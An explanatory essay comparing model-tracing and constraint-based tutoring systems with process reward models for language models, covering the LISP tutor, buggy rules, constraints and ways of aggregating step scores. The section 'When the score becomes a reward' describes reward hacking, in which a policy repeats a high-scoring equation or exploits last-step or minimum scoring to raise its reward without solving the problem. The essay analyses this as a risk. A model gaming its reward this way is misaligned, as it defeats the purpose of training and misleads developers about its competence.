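# Lessons from model-tracing tutors for process reward models

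## Two ways of judging a solution step by step

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that sets problems for students and responds to their work. Model-tracing tutors, which date from the 1980s, respond to each step of a solution as well as to the final answer. A step is any unit of a solution that gets its own judgement, such as a typed symbol, a line of algebra or a paragraph of reasoning. The tutor judges a step by looking for a sequence of hand-written rules that would have produced it. The best-known examples, Carnegie Mellon University's Cognitive Tutors, have long been used outside the laboratory. Corbett (2002), in *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I*, counted more than 125,000 students at about 700 sites in a single school year, and Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, put the American total at about 500,000 students a year.

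A process reward model (PRM) also judges steps, but the steps come from a language model. The PRM is a neural network trained on solutions with labeled steps, rather than a set of hand-written rules. It scores each step of a new solution, and users often read the score as the probability that the step is correct. Developers use these scores to rank finished answers, guide a search for better ones, and train the language model.

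No published work seems to compare model-tracing tutors and process reward models (PRMs) at length, so most parallels between them are inference. They differ fundamentally in how their judgements take effect. A tutor's judgement is meant to help a learner who has her own aims, such as understanding algebra or passing a test on Friday. A red mark changes what she knows only through how she interprets it, and she can ignore it. When developers train a language model on a PRM's scores, the scores feed directly into the calculation that updates the model. No learner can discount a faulty score, so whatever scores well becomes more frequent, even when the score is wrong.

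### One wrong line

In a small word problem, a student has to find a number that gives ten when you add three to it and double the result. The student writes three lines.

1. 2(x + 3) = 10
2. 2x + 3 = 10
3. x = 3.5

Line 1 is right. Line 2 contains the solution's only mistake. The 2 multiplies everything inside the brackets, so the line should read 2x + 6 = 10, which leads to x = 2. Line 3 gives the wrong answer to the problem, but it follows correctly from line 2 by subtracting 3 from both sides and halving the 7.

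A model-tracing tutor holds its knowledge of algebra as production rules. A production rule is an IF-THEN rule that links a goal and a situation to the next action of a competent solver. Corbett gives one for equations of the form x + a = b: if the goal is to solve for x, then subtract a from both sides. The rule that should have produced line 2 might run:

IF the goal is to solve an equation of the form a(x + b) = c
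THEN write ax + ab = c

The tutor needs other rules too, since a student could instead divide both sides by 2 and write x + 3 = 5. Aleven treats this flexibility as a basic requirement. In his demonstration tutor for adding fractions, a student adding 1/6 and 3/8 may choose 24, 48 or even 624 as the common denominator, and the rules cover each choice.

None of the correct rules yields 2x + 3 = 10. A buggy rule does. This is a production rule written to reproduce a known student error, so that the tutor can recognise the error when it turns up. Here it could carry the name "multiply only the first term":

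IF the goal is to solve an equation of the form a(x + b) = c
THEN write ax + b = c

With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 10, the rule generates line 2 exactly. The tutor can now reject the line and also display a message attached to the rule, perhaps that the 2 has to multiply the 3 as well. The Cognitive Tutor for equations has a stock of such messages. *Tutorial Dialog in an Equation Solving Intelligent Tutoring System* (Razzaq, 2004) gives an example in which a student divides both sides of −7 = −5y by 5, and the program displays a message that this leaves −y, so the student still has to remove the negative sign.

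Sleeman (1984), who called buggy rules "mal-rules", found in *Mis-generalization* that most of the errors he had noted among 15-year-olds came from a correct rule with one stage missing or replaced. For instance, a student who forgets to divide turns 4x = 6 into x = 6. The bracket error seems to fit this pattern, since it leaves out the second multiplication.

Somebody has to collect the errors first, though. PIXIE's developers gathered errors for their algebra tutor from written tests and interviews, and Moore and Sleeman (1988), in *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities*, acknowledged that the program could detect only errors already in its collection. Sleeman had a set of rules that accounted for most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds, but when he tried it on 24 pupils a year younger, a high percentage of their errors matched nothing in it.

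Systems differ in how they treat a line that no rule reproduces. According to Razzaq, the Cognitive Tutor assumes that the line is wrong and marks it orange. This policy treats a valid line that nobody foresaw the same way as a mistake. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) reports that other systems return no verdict.

An answer can be a poor guide to the error behind it, although checking only the answer would be much easier than checking the working too. Suppose a second student misreads the problem as "double a number and add three". She writes 2x + 3 = 10 as her first line and also arrives at 3.5, but she may have no trouble with brackets. The program PIXIE at first compared only the student's final answer with the answers its rules predicted. Moore and Sleeman found that even for a task as simple as 3x + 4x = 21, two different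 faulty methods could produce the same answer, so they revised the program to look at the lines of working as well.

The tutor uses its judgement of each step twice. Within the problem, it uses it to give feedback and hints. The tutor flags line 2 as soon as the student enters it. Koedinger and Aleven (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, explain that she then either finds a correct line herself or gets one from the last in a series of hints. In a Cognitive Tutor, x = 3.5 would normally never appear, because the student would not get past line 2 without correcting it.

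Between problems, the tutor uses the record of right and wrong steps to choose the next exercise. A procedure called knowledge tracing estimates, for each rule, the probability that the student has learned it. Our student gets credit for setting up the equation but none for expanding the brackets, so the tutor assigns more problems with brackets. Corbett estimated that step-by-step feedback alone can raise achievement by one standard deviation over ordinary instruction, and that choosing exercises this way can add as much as half a standard deviation more. He helped build these tutors, and the second figure comes from work with a programming tutor, so neither estimate may hold in general. Still, they explain why the developers thought writing the rules was worth the effort.

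### Scores in place of rules

A PRM given the same three lines might return 0.97 for line 1, 0.08 for line 2 and 0.90 for line 3. (The numbers are invented, but a PRM's output has this form.) The low score falls on the line with the error, as the tutor's red mark did, but it doesn't show whether the error is a bracket error or a copying error, so a user who wants to know the reason has to look for it. Because the PRM doesn't rely on a list of known errors, it can score any line, though the score may be very unreliable for lines unlike anything in its training data.

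Line 3's score of 0.90 makes sense if the PRM scores whether a line follows from the one before. A PRM that scored the chance of still reaching the right answer should give line 3 almost nothing, because the solution can no longer be recovered by then. Which of these a PRM scores depends on what the labels in its training data meant.

An outcome reward, by contrast, is a score that depends only on the final answer. The student's answer is 3.5 and the correct answer is 2, so the solution scores 0, and the sound first line gets the same 0 as the faulty second line. An outcome reward can also give full credit to faulty work. If the student had written 2x + 3 = 10 and then subtracted 6 instead of 3, she would have got 2x = 4 and x = 2. Her two errors would have cancelled, and the solution would have scored the full 1.

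A step-by-step score avoids both problems, but a person or an automated method must label every step of the training examples. In a comparison table, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the annotation cost as low for outcome scoring and high for process scoring. Running the PRM also takes more compute, because it has to score each step.

### From three scores to one

To compare whole solutions, a developer needs one score for each. An aggregation rule combines the step scores into a single score for the trace (the full written solution). For the student's three lines, the mean is 0.65, the minimum is 0.08 and the last score is 0.90. The same step scores therefore make the trace look middling, very poor or excellent, depending on the rule.

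This matters most in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n solutions to the same problem and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 2 and the other solution is correct but divides first: 2(x + 3) = 10, then x + 3 = 5, then x = 2. Suppose also that the PRM's training data had few solutions like this, and it scores the three lines 0.97, 0.55 and 0.40.

| Aggregation rule | Wrong trace, x = 3.5 | Correct trace, x = 2 | Trace selected |
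|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.64 | wrong |
| Minimum | 0.08 | 0.40 | correct |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.40 | wrong |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.21 | correct |

Neither the minimum nor the product of the step scores is always the best rule, even though one false line invalidates a proof. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier work in using the product for PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for several others whose scores are not probabilities. In the experiments of *SPARE* (2025), the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than a model that scored only outcomes, and using the last step's score worked best.

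PRMs' mistakes may partly explain the conflicting findings. If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, one false alarm is enough to give a correct solution a low score. Taking the product of the step scores also penalizes length, so ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. How the training steps were labeled seems to matter too, and *SPARE* links the conflicting findings to differences in annotation.

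A developer can also choose an answer by weighted vote. *SCAN* (2025) describes a method that takes each solution's lowest step score, adds up these scores for solutions with the same answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. This did better than picking the single solution with the highest minimum.

So a PRM's published accuracy depends on the aggregation rule as well as the PRM, and the margins between methods are often thin. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used six language models to write between 8 and 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Selection with the paper's own PRM gave the right answer 74.4% of the time on average. A rival method scored 73.4%, or 72.1% when trained without outcome labels. A different aggregation rule could reverse such an order by changing two or three choices in a hundred.

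Beam search uses the scores while the solutions are still being written, whereas best-of-n uses them only once the solutions are complete. The program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (four, in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*), extends each by several next steps, scores the results and again keeps only the best. It would probably drop the line 2x + 3 = 10, with its score of 0.08, before the language model had written anything after it. This is the closest a PRM comes to the tutor that stops a student at line 2. An outcome reward cannot be used this way, because a partial solution has no answer to check.

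### When the score becomes a reward

Unlike ranking and search, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many solutions, and each receives a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of rounds, the policy tends to write the kinds of solutions that earned high rewards.

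Step scores can distinguish a near miss from nonsense even when a policy fails every attempt at a hard problem, whereas an outcome reward gives all of those attempts 0. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) offers some evidence from data analysis, comparing a model trained with process rewards to one trained with outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards alone, the model's output became less varied and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. With process rewards, the reward kept rising and the resulting model was more accurate, scoring 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench. The accuracy is stronger evidence than the rising reward, which proves little by itself.

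A higher reward proves little because of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. Suppose the reward for a solution is the sum of its step scores. A policy can then alternate between 2(x + 3) = 10 and 10 = 2(x + 3), earning about 0.97 per line without getting any closer to finding x. Other ways of combining the scores can be exploited too. If only the last score counts, a solution with a tidy final line can score well despite an earlier mistake. If only the minimum counts, the policy has an incentive to write as few lines as possible, since each extra line could receive a lower score.

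*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless rates process rewards as harder to hack than outcome rewards. It also presents PRMs as an application of a known theorem that certain step-by-step bonuses leave the best possible policy unchanged. Both claims seem too general. The theorem covers bonuses that measure the change in some fixed quantity from one step to the next, so that they cancel out over the whole solution. Raw step scores do not cancel when added together, as the repeated equation shows. A process reward does make it harder to earn reward through two errors that cancel. But a program that compares the answer with the known answer, 2, leaves a policy little to exploit except luck, whereas a PRM is a neural network that makes mistakes, and training will reward any solution the PRM overrates.

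Best-of-n selection has a mild form of the same trouble. The more solutions the language model writes, the more likely it is that the PRM will give a high score to a wrong one. That error affects only one answer to one problem, whereas in training it would make similar solutions more likely the next time. This can happen without the policy having any motive. A student who gets a tutor's approval without learning anything presumably does have a motive, if only to finish sooner, and a teacher can talk to her about it.

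## The LISP tutor and its production rules

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began building tutors in 1983, mainly to test a theory of learning. The theory, ACT*, held that a skill such as programming consists largely of production rules, which people acquire by using them. If that was right, a computer with the same rules should be able to follow a student through a problem, and a student who practiced acting as the rules specify should learn. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues recalled in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995) that nobody could be sure at the outset that the rules wouldn't have major gaps. The group also built tutors for geometry and algebra, but most of its evidence comes from the LISP tutor, which helped beginners write short programs.

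LISP is a programming language whose programs are nested lists in parentheses. Each list starts with the name of a function, so (+ 2 3) gives 5 and (car x) gives the first element of the list x. One of the tutor's rules deals with getting at a list's second element:

IF the goal is to get the second element of a list
THEN write car, and set a subgoal of supplying the list's tail

The tail is the list without its first element, so the first element of the tail is the second element of the whole list. The rule produces one visible symbol, car, and a subgoal for another rule to handle. Anderson, Boyle and colleagues (1986), in *Cognitive Modelling and Intelligent Tutoring*, put the number of rules at about 500, enough to write the programs in an introductory textbook. Some of the rules are plans. When a function has to inspect every item in an arbitrarily complicated list, for example, one rule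 is to use recursion, which means the function calls itself on smaller pieces of the list. Nothing appears on the screen when a student chooses a plan like this.

### Matching a symbol to a rule

In the algebra example a step was a whole line. The LISP tutor judged nearly every symbol as the student typed it, using roughly this procedure:

1. Find every rule, correct or buggy, whose IF part fits the current goal and the code so far.
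2. Work out the symbol each of these rules would produce, and compare it with the symbol the student typed.
3. If the symbol matches a correct rule, show no message and move the cursor to the next gap in the program.
4. If it matches a buggy rule, delete it, show the message attached to the rule and let the student try again.
5. If it matches nothing, treat it as an error of unknown kind and let the student try again.

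The tutor also supplied the next symbol, with an explanation, when the student asked for it or seemed to be floundering. It treated a student as floundering after three errors of the same type or two errors that matched no rule.

How much harm the last step does depends on how often students have good ideas that the developers didn't foresee.

### An exercise in counting down

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the tutor with an invented student, who makes errors about 30% of the time, twice the usual rate. Her exercise is to write a function, create-list, that takes a positive whole number and returns all the numbers from 1 up to it. Given 8, it should return (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8). The instructions add that she should count down, because each new number can then go on the front of the list. With the variables renamed, the finished program is:

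```
(defun create-list (n)
  (let ((counter n)
        (result (list n)))
    (loop
      (cond ((equal counter 1) (return result)))
      (setq counter (1- counter))
      (setq result (cons counter result)))))
```

Given 3, the program sets the counter to 3 and the result list to (3). Each pass through the loop lowers the counter by one and adds its new value to the front of the list, which becomes (2 3) and then (1 2 3). The counter is now 1, so the program returns the list.

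The student needs a lot of correction to get there. She types loop and gets a message to create some variables first. She then types let, the operator that creates them, and a menu appears with options to set up the list of results, set up the counter, or let the tutor choose. She needs both variables and could create them in either order, but she picks the names herself, and a name like x wouldn't show which variable she meant. The tutor can't match a symbol to a rule without the goal behind it, so it shows a disambiguation menu like this one whenever more than one goal is possible.

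She picks the counter and sets it to 1. The tutor tells her that the counter can't start from a constant, and asks how the function receives its starting value. Later she types lop, and the tutor asks whether she meant loop. When she wants the program to return the list, she types the variable's name but forgets the operator return. Near the end she uses list where she needs cons, and the tutor explains with an example that applying list to 7 and (8) gives (7 (8)), a list inside a list, when she wants (7 8).

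Most of these are plain errors, but setting the counter to 1 is not. As Anderson and colleagues note, a program can start at 1, count up, add each number to the end of the list and return the same answer. The tutor redirects her because the exercise is meant to give practice in counting down. That is reasonable teaching, and the instructions did ask for counting down, but the tutor has still rejected a symbol that could have begun a working program.

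A dialogue that Anderson and colleagues printed in 1986 has clearer cases. A student is writing a function for factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1). He starts to test whether a number is zero with the general function `equal`, and gets a message to use a function made for testing zero. When he tries to subtract 1 with the function `difference`, he gets a message that this "would work in this case" but that `sub1`, which exists for subtracting 1, is recommended. He has to use `sub1`. So some of the tutor's rules were meant to catch code that works but isn't what an expert would write. Anyone measuring the tutor's accuracy would have to decide beforehand whether rejecting `difference` counts as a mistake.

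### Keeping the student on a known path

Inferring a person's plan from her actions is a standard problem in artificial intelligence called plan recognition, and it is very hard in its general form. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of unobserved decisions. Suppose three rules could apply at each of ten decisions, and the student types nothing until she has made all ten. The tutor would have to compare her work with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of rules. If it could observe and settle each decision as she made it, it would compare only three rules at a time, or thirty in all.

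Even a visible symbol can be ambiguous. A student who types `list` instead of `cons` may not understand the difference, or may have made a slip despite understanding it, and both errors look the same on the screen. The tutor also had to keep pace with students' typing, since they wouldn't wait minutes for a program to interpret their work. In 1986, on machines with about three megabytes of memory, it was only just fast enough to satisfy them.

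The early tutor dealt with all this by preventing ambiguity from building up. As Corbett and Anderson explain in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (1990), the standard version made students enter code top down and left to right. If a student's intention was unclear, she chose it from a menu. She had to correct each error before going on, so her program never contained more than one at a time. PROUST, another tutoring program of the 1980s, commented on finished programs and so had to disentangle several errors at once.

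These restrictions had drawbacks. Students disliked stopping for menus. Some of the group's tutors imposed one interpretation on an ambiguous action instead of waiting to see what the student did next. Exercises had to stay small, even when a larger one would have used only familiar rules. In *Interactive Student Modeling in a Computer-based Lisp Tutor*, Farrell, Anderson and Reiser (1984) left out debugging altogether, reasoning that their tutor never let a student finish with an incorrect program.

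To reduce computation, the group had part of the LISP tutor generate the possible solutions to an exercise in advance and then look up the student's place among them. This was possible because many sequences of rules differ only in the order of nearly independent steps. The change made the tutor faster, but the solutions still came only from its rules, so it recognized no more programs than before.

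### Working programs that matched no rule

For an experiment on the timing of feedback, the group built three freer versions of the tutor, in which students could type code in any order and edit it at will. One version put unrecognized code in bold type, another checked code only on request, and the third gave no advice, though students could still find out whether a finished program was correct. In all three, a student could write a working program that matched no sequence of rules, so the tutor ran any unrecognized program on test cases and accepted it if it gave the right results.

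The LISP tutor's policy of treating unrecognized work as wrong was nearly always right. Anderson and colleagues reported in 1995 that when a finished program matched no rule, it worked only about 5% of the time. This is an impressive result for a set of hand-written rules.

The 5% is the share of unrecognized programs that worked, so it doesn't imply that the rules covered 95% of working programs. The share of working programs that the rules missed also depends on how many programs they recognized, which Anderson and colleagues don't report alongside the 5%. Suppose there are 1,000 finished programs and every recognized one works. If the rules recognize 700, then 5% of the other 300, or 15, also work, so the rules miss 15 of 715 working programs, or about 2%. If they recognize only 200, then 5% of the other 800, or 40, also work, so they miss 40 of 240, or about 17%.

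The way students reached their answers may also have kept the figure low. In two of the versions, a student couldn't go on to the next exercise until her program worked. In the 1990 experiment, students without tutoring had to try at least five times before they could give up. If the 5% counts every attempt, one student's five failed drafts of a single program would count five times as much as another student's unusual program that worked on the first try.

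The exercises were short, and some, like create-list, prescribed the method. The students had also read instructional material written to teach the rules that the tutor used. Probably few of them, therefore, came up with other solutions. The editor supplied templates for function calls and closed the parentheses, which removed some chances for error and perhaps some variety.

The version with bold type narrowed the range of solutions further. Corbett and Anderson say the tutor recognizes "one or more roughly optimal solutions" to each exercise, and they accept that marking all other code in bold guides students towards these. Students knew that code in bold might still work, but they corrected 58% of their errors immediately anyway. They probably replaced some unusual but promising code before running it.

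This last effect can't explain the whole result, because the version without advice didn't steer anybody and the version that waited for requests seldom did. All three versions had the short exercises and the matching instruction. These, along with the students being beginners, seem the likelier reasons that so few unrecognized programs worked. A beginner who writes something that no expert rule produces has usually made a mistake, whereas a good programmer may well have found another way. A tutor with the same rules would therefore make more false rejections as its students improved. No experiment separated these influences, though the group could have tried giving experienced programmers longer exercises with no prescribed method. Students on the Carnegie Mellon course did write somewhat larger programs, but outside the tutor.

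The rules for errors had gaps too. In 1986 Anderson and colleagues said they could account for at best about 80% of the errors they saw. They had found many of these errors by watching students use the tutor, and added buggy rules one at a time. The remaining errors were too rare, or too far from any correct answer, to be worth analyzing. A missing buggy rule does much less damage than a missing correct rule, which leads the tutor to reject good work. When a buggy rule is missing, the tutor still rejects the error but can't explain it.

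### How the problem reaches the model

The rules could not process exercises written in English. Modeling how students understand the text was too big a task, so the developers wrote out by hand what they assumed a student would understand from it. Anderson and colleagues admit that "it is hard to resist building into that representation part of the solution". They add that they may therefore have misrepresented both the problem students face and the skills they need to learn.

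Create-list shows how easily this could happen. The tutor works from a template for numeric iteration, which calls for a counter and a variable to hold the results. A beginner reading the exercise has to discover for herself that she needs a loop at all, and that the loop needs two variables. If the developers' version of the goal already mentions numeric iteration, the model starts with that much of the design done. Everything it then generates belongs to one family of programs, and a recursive program, however good, falls outside it. (The 1995 paper doesn't print the encoding for create-list, so this is a guess at where the help came in.)

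The admission matters for interpreting the tutor's accuracy. A model that receives half the plan along with the problem has far fewer possibilities to consider, so it can follow students quickly and with little ambiguity. Part of its success in tracing them would then come from how the developers interpreted each exercise rather than from the rules, and that part wouldn't carry over to an exercise nobody had encoded.

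### Early results in teaching

The group made bold claims for the tutor at first but was more careful by 1986. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 1984 that an evaluation had confirmed their belief that the tutor was about twice as effective as classroom instruction and half as effective as a good private tutor, but they didn't describe the study. Reiser, Anderson and Farrell (1985), in *Dynamic Student Modelling in an Intelligent Tutor for LISP Programming*, said that field tests in college classes demonstrated an advantage over conventional teaching. In 1986 Anderson and colleagues conceded that they had no truly satisfactory evaluations, and said only that the tutors seemed better than solving problems without a tutor.

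The studies the group later described in more detail compared the tutor with practice on the same exercises without it. In the fall of 1984, the group taught a short LISP course at Carnegie Mellon. All the students attended lectures and worked through a fixed set of exercises, some with the tutor and some in an ordinary LISP environment. Those with the tutor finished the exercises 30% faster and did 43% better on a later test.

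In a later laboratory study, students read the same text and attempted the same exercises with or without the tutor. This time the tutor group finished 64% faster and scored 30% higher. Students working alone failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think these unsolved exercises, rather than better explanations or deeper understanding, account for the whole difference in scores. They suggest that students working alone might have caught up with enough time.

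The experiment that Corbett and Anderson reported in 1990 fits this explanation. Its 55 students did only the first 20 exercises of the course, which most people could eventually solve unaided. Neither test scores nor completion times differed significantly between students with some form of tutoring and students with none. The tutor's main benefit therefore seems to have been helping students finish hard exercises that they would otherwise have failed to solve or spent far longer on.

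There is also evidence that the rules describe something real about how people learn to program. Corbett and Anderson timed students each time they had occasion to use a given rule. In the second lesson with the standard tutor, the average time fell from 18.9 seconds on the first occasion to 14.5 on the second and 8.9 on the third, while accuracy rose from 83% to 90% and then 95%. These numbers alone are weak evidence, because people get faster at almost anything they repeat. Anderson and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing rules with symbols. Several different rules can lead a student to type the same symbol, and improvement depended on practice with the rule, not the symbol. This gave them grounds for estimating a student's mastery of each rule separately.

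These results don't show that the tutor's rejections were correct. A student who has to write `sub1` instead of `difference` loses a few seconds and learns a useful function. Having a good idea rejected doesn't make it harder for her to pass the test. A tutor that is often too strict can still teach well if the path it requires is a good one, but a language model trained on step scores lacks this protection against an overly strict scorer.

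The LISP tutor's record suggests that a PRM will look accurate while the space of solutions is narrow, and will reject valid steps once that space widens. A PRM has no menus or templates, but its training data may narrow the space similarly if most of the examples come from a few language models solving familiar problems by familiar methods. To test this prediction, one could collect correct solutions to the same problems by common and unusual methods, and compare how often the PRM gives a valid step a low score in each group. The problems have to be the same because the unusual solutions might otherwise just be harder to judge. If the two rates are about equal, the prediction is wrong. The test also needs a way to check that steps are valid independently of the PRM, just as the LISP tutor used test cases to check programs that its rules had failed to recognize.

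## One subject, two tutors: rules and constraints compared

Constraint-based tutors check all solutions against conditions that every correct solution must meet, without modeling how the student produced them. The LISP tutor took roughly this approach with programs that matched none of its rules, judging them by the result.

The idea came from the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson, who was studying children's arithmetic in the 1980s. Ohlsson (2015), in *Constraint-Based Modeling*, recalls how baffling it was that a child could subtract 65 from 324 and get 341. The child has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a tutor with a buggy rule for that habit could recognize it. But a tutor could tell that the answer is wrong without such a rule, since taking 65 away can't leave more than 324. Ohlsson proposed building tutors from checks like this one. The checks state correct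 knowledge of the subject, so developers wouldn't have to collect students' errors first. They would need many checks, though, since a wrong answer such as 269 passes this one (the correct answer is 259).

### One rule and one constraint

A constraint has a relevance condition, which specifies when it applies, and a satisfaction condition, which specifies what must then be true. A solution violates the constraint only if it meets the first condition and fails the second. Ohlsson's everyday example is a traffic law: if you are driving in New Zealand, you had better be on the left. A driver in France can't violate this law because the relevance condition isn't met.

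Suppose a student knows that angles A and B of a triangle are both 65° and has to find angle C. Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling*, give a rule and a constraint for this step, which in slightly simpler words are:

IF the goal is to find an angle of a triangle and the other two angles are known
THEN write 180 minus the sum of the other two

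RELEVANT IF two angles of a triangle are known and the student has written a size for the third
SATISFIED IF that size is 180 minus the sum of the other two

The rule and the constraint express the same geometry, but only the rule can produce an answer. A model-tracing tutor can run its rules to work out a hint for a stuck student. The constraint doesn't apply until the student has written something.

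By default, a strict model tracer treats any step it can't derive as wrong, while a constraint-based tutor accepts any step that violates no constraint. Suppose the model tracer has only the one rule, the constraint-based tutor has only the one constraint, and the student takes an unusual route. She extends side AB beyond B and finds that the exterior angle there is 115°. An exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so C is 115° − 65°, or 50°.

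| Student writes | Correct? | Model tracer | Constraint-based tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 50° | yes | accepts | accepts |
| C = 65° | no | rejects | rejects |
| Exterior angle = 115° | yes | rejects | accepts |
| Exterior angle = 125° | no | rejects | accepts |

The model tracer misjudges the 115°, and the constraint-based tutor misjudges the 125°. If the student continues from 125°, she will get 60° for C, and the constraint will then apply. The tutor will catch her error one line late and flag a subtraction she did correctly.

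Mitrovic and her co-authors describe the default in constraint-based tutors as "innocent until proven guilty" and the default in model-tracing tutors as the reverse. Which default does more harm depends on how often students' unexpected solutions are correct. Only about 5% of the finished programs that the LISP tutor didn't recognize worked, so it was reasonable to assume they were wrong. Neither of the comparative studies below measured the corresponding figure for a constraint-based tutor, which is the share of unflagged solutions that are wrong.

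Developers repair a model tracer by adding correct rules, which can only make it accept more, and a constraint-based tutor by adding constraints, which can only make it reject more. SQL-Tutor, the first constraint-based tutor, teaches students to write database queries in SQL. It had 400 constraints when it was first evaluated in 1998. In *Implementing CBM*, Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2015) report that it later had over 700, but they don't say how many of the additions made the tutor reject wrong answers it had been accepting. Ohlsson still lists as an open question how to tell whether a set of constraints is complete.

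KERMIT, a constraint-based tutor for database design, requires every ordinary entity (a kind of thing the database records) in a student's diagram to have a key attribute that identifies it. An empty diagram has no entities, so it can't violate this constraint. Some constraints therefore have to check that the required elements are present, and which elements are required depends on the exercise.

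In *Constraint-Based Knowledge Representation for Individualized Instruction*, Ohlsson and Mitrovic acknowledge that an incomplete set of constraints may pass wrong solutions. SQL-Tutor deals with this by storing one correct query for each exercise, and they explain that some of its constraints compare the student's query with the stored one. These constraints allow for differences in wording. If the stored query asks for prices BETWEEN 10 AND 20, a student may instead write both price >= 10 and price <= 20.

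She could also write NOT (price < 10 OR price > 20), which selects the same rows. If the developers hadn't thought of that version, the tutor might report that a required condition was missing. Comparing her answer with a stored one therefore closes one gap but brings back some of the model tracer's problem, because somebody again has to foresee the valid alternatives.

### Database design

Developers rarely build two tutors for one subject because even one is expensive. The 2003 paper describes an exception. Antonija Mitrovic and Brent Martin, who built constraint-based tutors in New Zealand, worked with Kenneth Koedinger, who at Carnegie Mellon built model-tracing tutors called Cognitive Tutors. They rebuilt part of KERMIT as a model-tracing tutor, KERMIT-MT.

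In a typical exercise, a student designs a database from a written description of a university where some students live in halls, each hall has a unique name and each student has a unique number. She draws a diagram of the entities, their attributes and the relationships between them. There is no standard procedure for getting from the text to the diagram, so the subject is hard to capture in rules.

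Koedinger wrote 25 production rules in about 20 hours. KERMIT's 23 constraints cover more of the same material, including attributes with several parts or values, which the rules leave out. Adding exercises also took more work in KERMIT-MT. For KERMIT, an author tags phrases in the text and supplies one correct diagram. For KERMIT-MT, the author has to spell out the meaning of every relevant noun, verb and modifier, along with any necessary background knowledge not stated in the text.

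In return, KERMIT-MT could give hints about how to think through the next step, and its buggy rules gave specific messages for particular errors. KERMIT commented only on errors in what the student had drawn. Mitrovic and colleagues concluded that model tracing suits subjects with well-defined strategies, where detailed advice is worth the effort, and that constraints suit subjects without such strategies or projects short of time. They didn't compare what students learned from the two tutors. Their finding that the model tracer was harder to build is partly a judgement, because they report no hours for writing the 23 constraints.

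### Hypothesis testing

Two years later, three outsiders, Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms*. At Seton Hall University, they built one tutor of each kind to teach statistical hypothesis testing. In their example, a company will open a shop only if the average household income in an area is above $78,000. A sample of households averages $78,560. The student has to decide whether the sample is good enough evidence that the area's average is above $78,000, or whether the extra $560 could easily be chance.

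The final answer to such a problem is either "reject the null hypothesis" or "do not reject the null hypothesis", so constraints can show that it is wrong but have nothing else to check. The group therefore made students enter their intermediate results as well, and the constraints checked those. They thought this brought the solution process back into a method meant to ignore it, and they concluded that constraints are feasible only where the solution itself is rich in information, as an SQL query is, unlike a single number. The conclusion seems a little strong, because any teacher can ask students to show their work. But constraints can check reasoning only where students have to write it down.

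They also found that detecting an error was easier than explaining it. For the sample 2, 4 and 6, the squared distances from the mean add up to 8. To find the sample standard deviation, the student should divide by 2, one less than the number of values, and take the square root, which gives 2. A student who divides by 3 gets about 1.63. A constraint requiring the correct value catches this error, but it would also catch an answer of 17 and give the same message. To tell the student that she had used the formula for a whole population, the group had to add a constraint that the value should not be 1.63. They called this a "buggy constraint" because it did the job of a buggy rule.

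Some constraints turned out to be useless. One was that a student who had chosen the z statistic should not also enter a value for the t statistic. This is correct, but when the group later wrote rules for the same subject, they couldn't think of any likely reasoning that would lead a student to break it. By thinking about how students work, they identified 12 such constraints among their 43.

Their model tracer had 76 rules and took longer to build than the constraint-based tutor, about 191 person-days against 143 when their estimates are added up. These totals depend heavily on circumstances. The group spent 60 days writing its own constraint-checking program but used a free program to run the rules. Writing the constraints took 18 days, while the 120 days spent on rules include learning the free program. Apart from that learning time, the group thought a constraint and its matching rules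 took about equally long to write. The extra work was in the rules for planning a solution, which a constraint-based tutor doesn't need.

The group also tried two established tutors, SQL-Tutor and Ms. Lindquist. SQL-Tutor accepted a query with OR where it needed AND, and another that joined two tables on the wrong field. It also rejected a correct query that the group thought a student might well write. Using double quotation marks instead of single ones produced six error messages. The group couldn't get Ms. Lindquist, a model-tracing tutor that teaches students to turn word problems into algebra, to give a wrong response.

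We would expect the two wrong acceptances from the constraint-based default, and the wrong rejection is consistent with the comparison with a stored answer. But the trial was brief, and the group doesn't say how many queries it tried, so we can't calculate an error rate. The group also concedes that algebra may be the easier subject.

### The dispute of 2006

Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2006) disputed many of these conclusions in *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal*. The Seton Hall group replied the same year in *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, where they aimed to refute the critique and extended their own criticism to constraint-based modeling in general.

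The main disagreement was over buggy constraints. In 2015 Mitrovic and Ohlsson still called it a misconception that they were needed, because constraints are meant to encode correct knowledge. Two arguments support their view. First, collections of student errors don't transfer well from one group of students to another, whereas correct SQL is the same everywhere. Second, a tutor may not need such a detailed diagnosis. Ohlsson and Mitrovic point out that a student model with a hundred rules of ten expressions each contains a thousand small claims about what is in the student's head, far more than what she types can confirm. The tutor only has to choose one of a limited number of messages. If a query names no tables in its FROM clause, the student needs to be told what that clause is for, whatever her reason for leaving them out.

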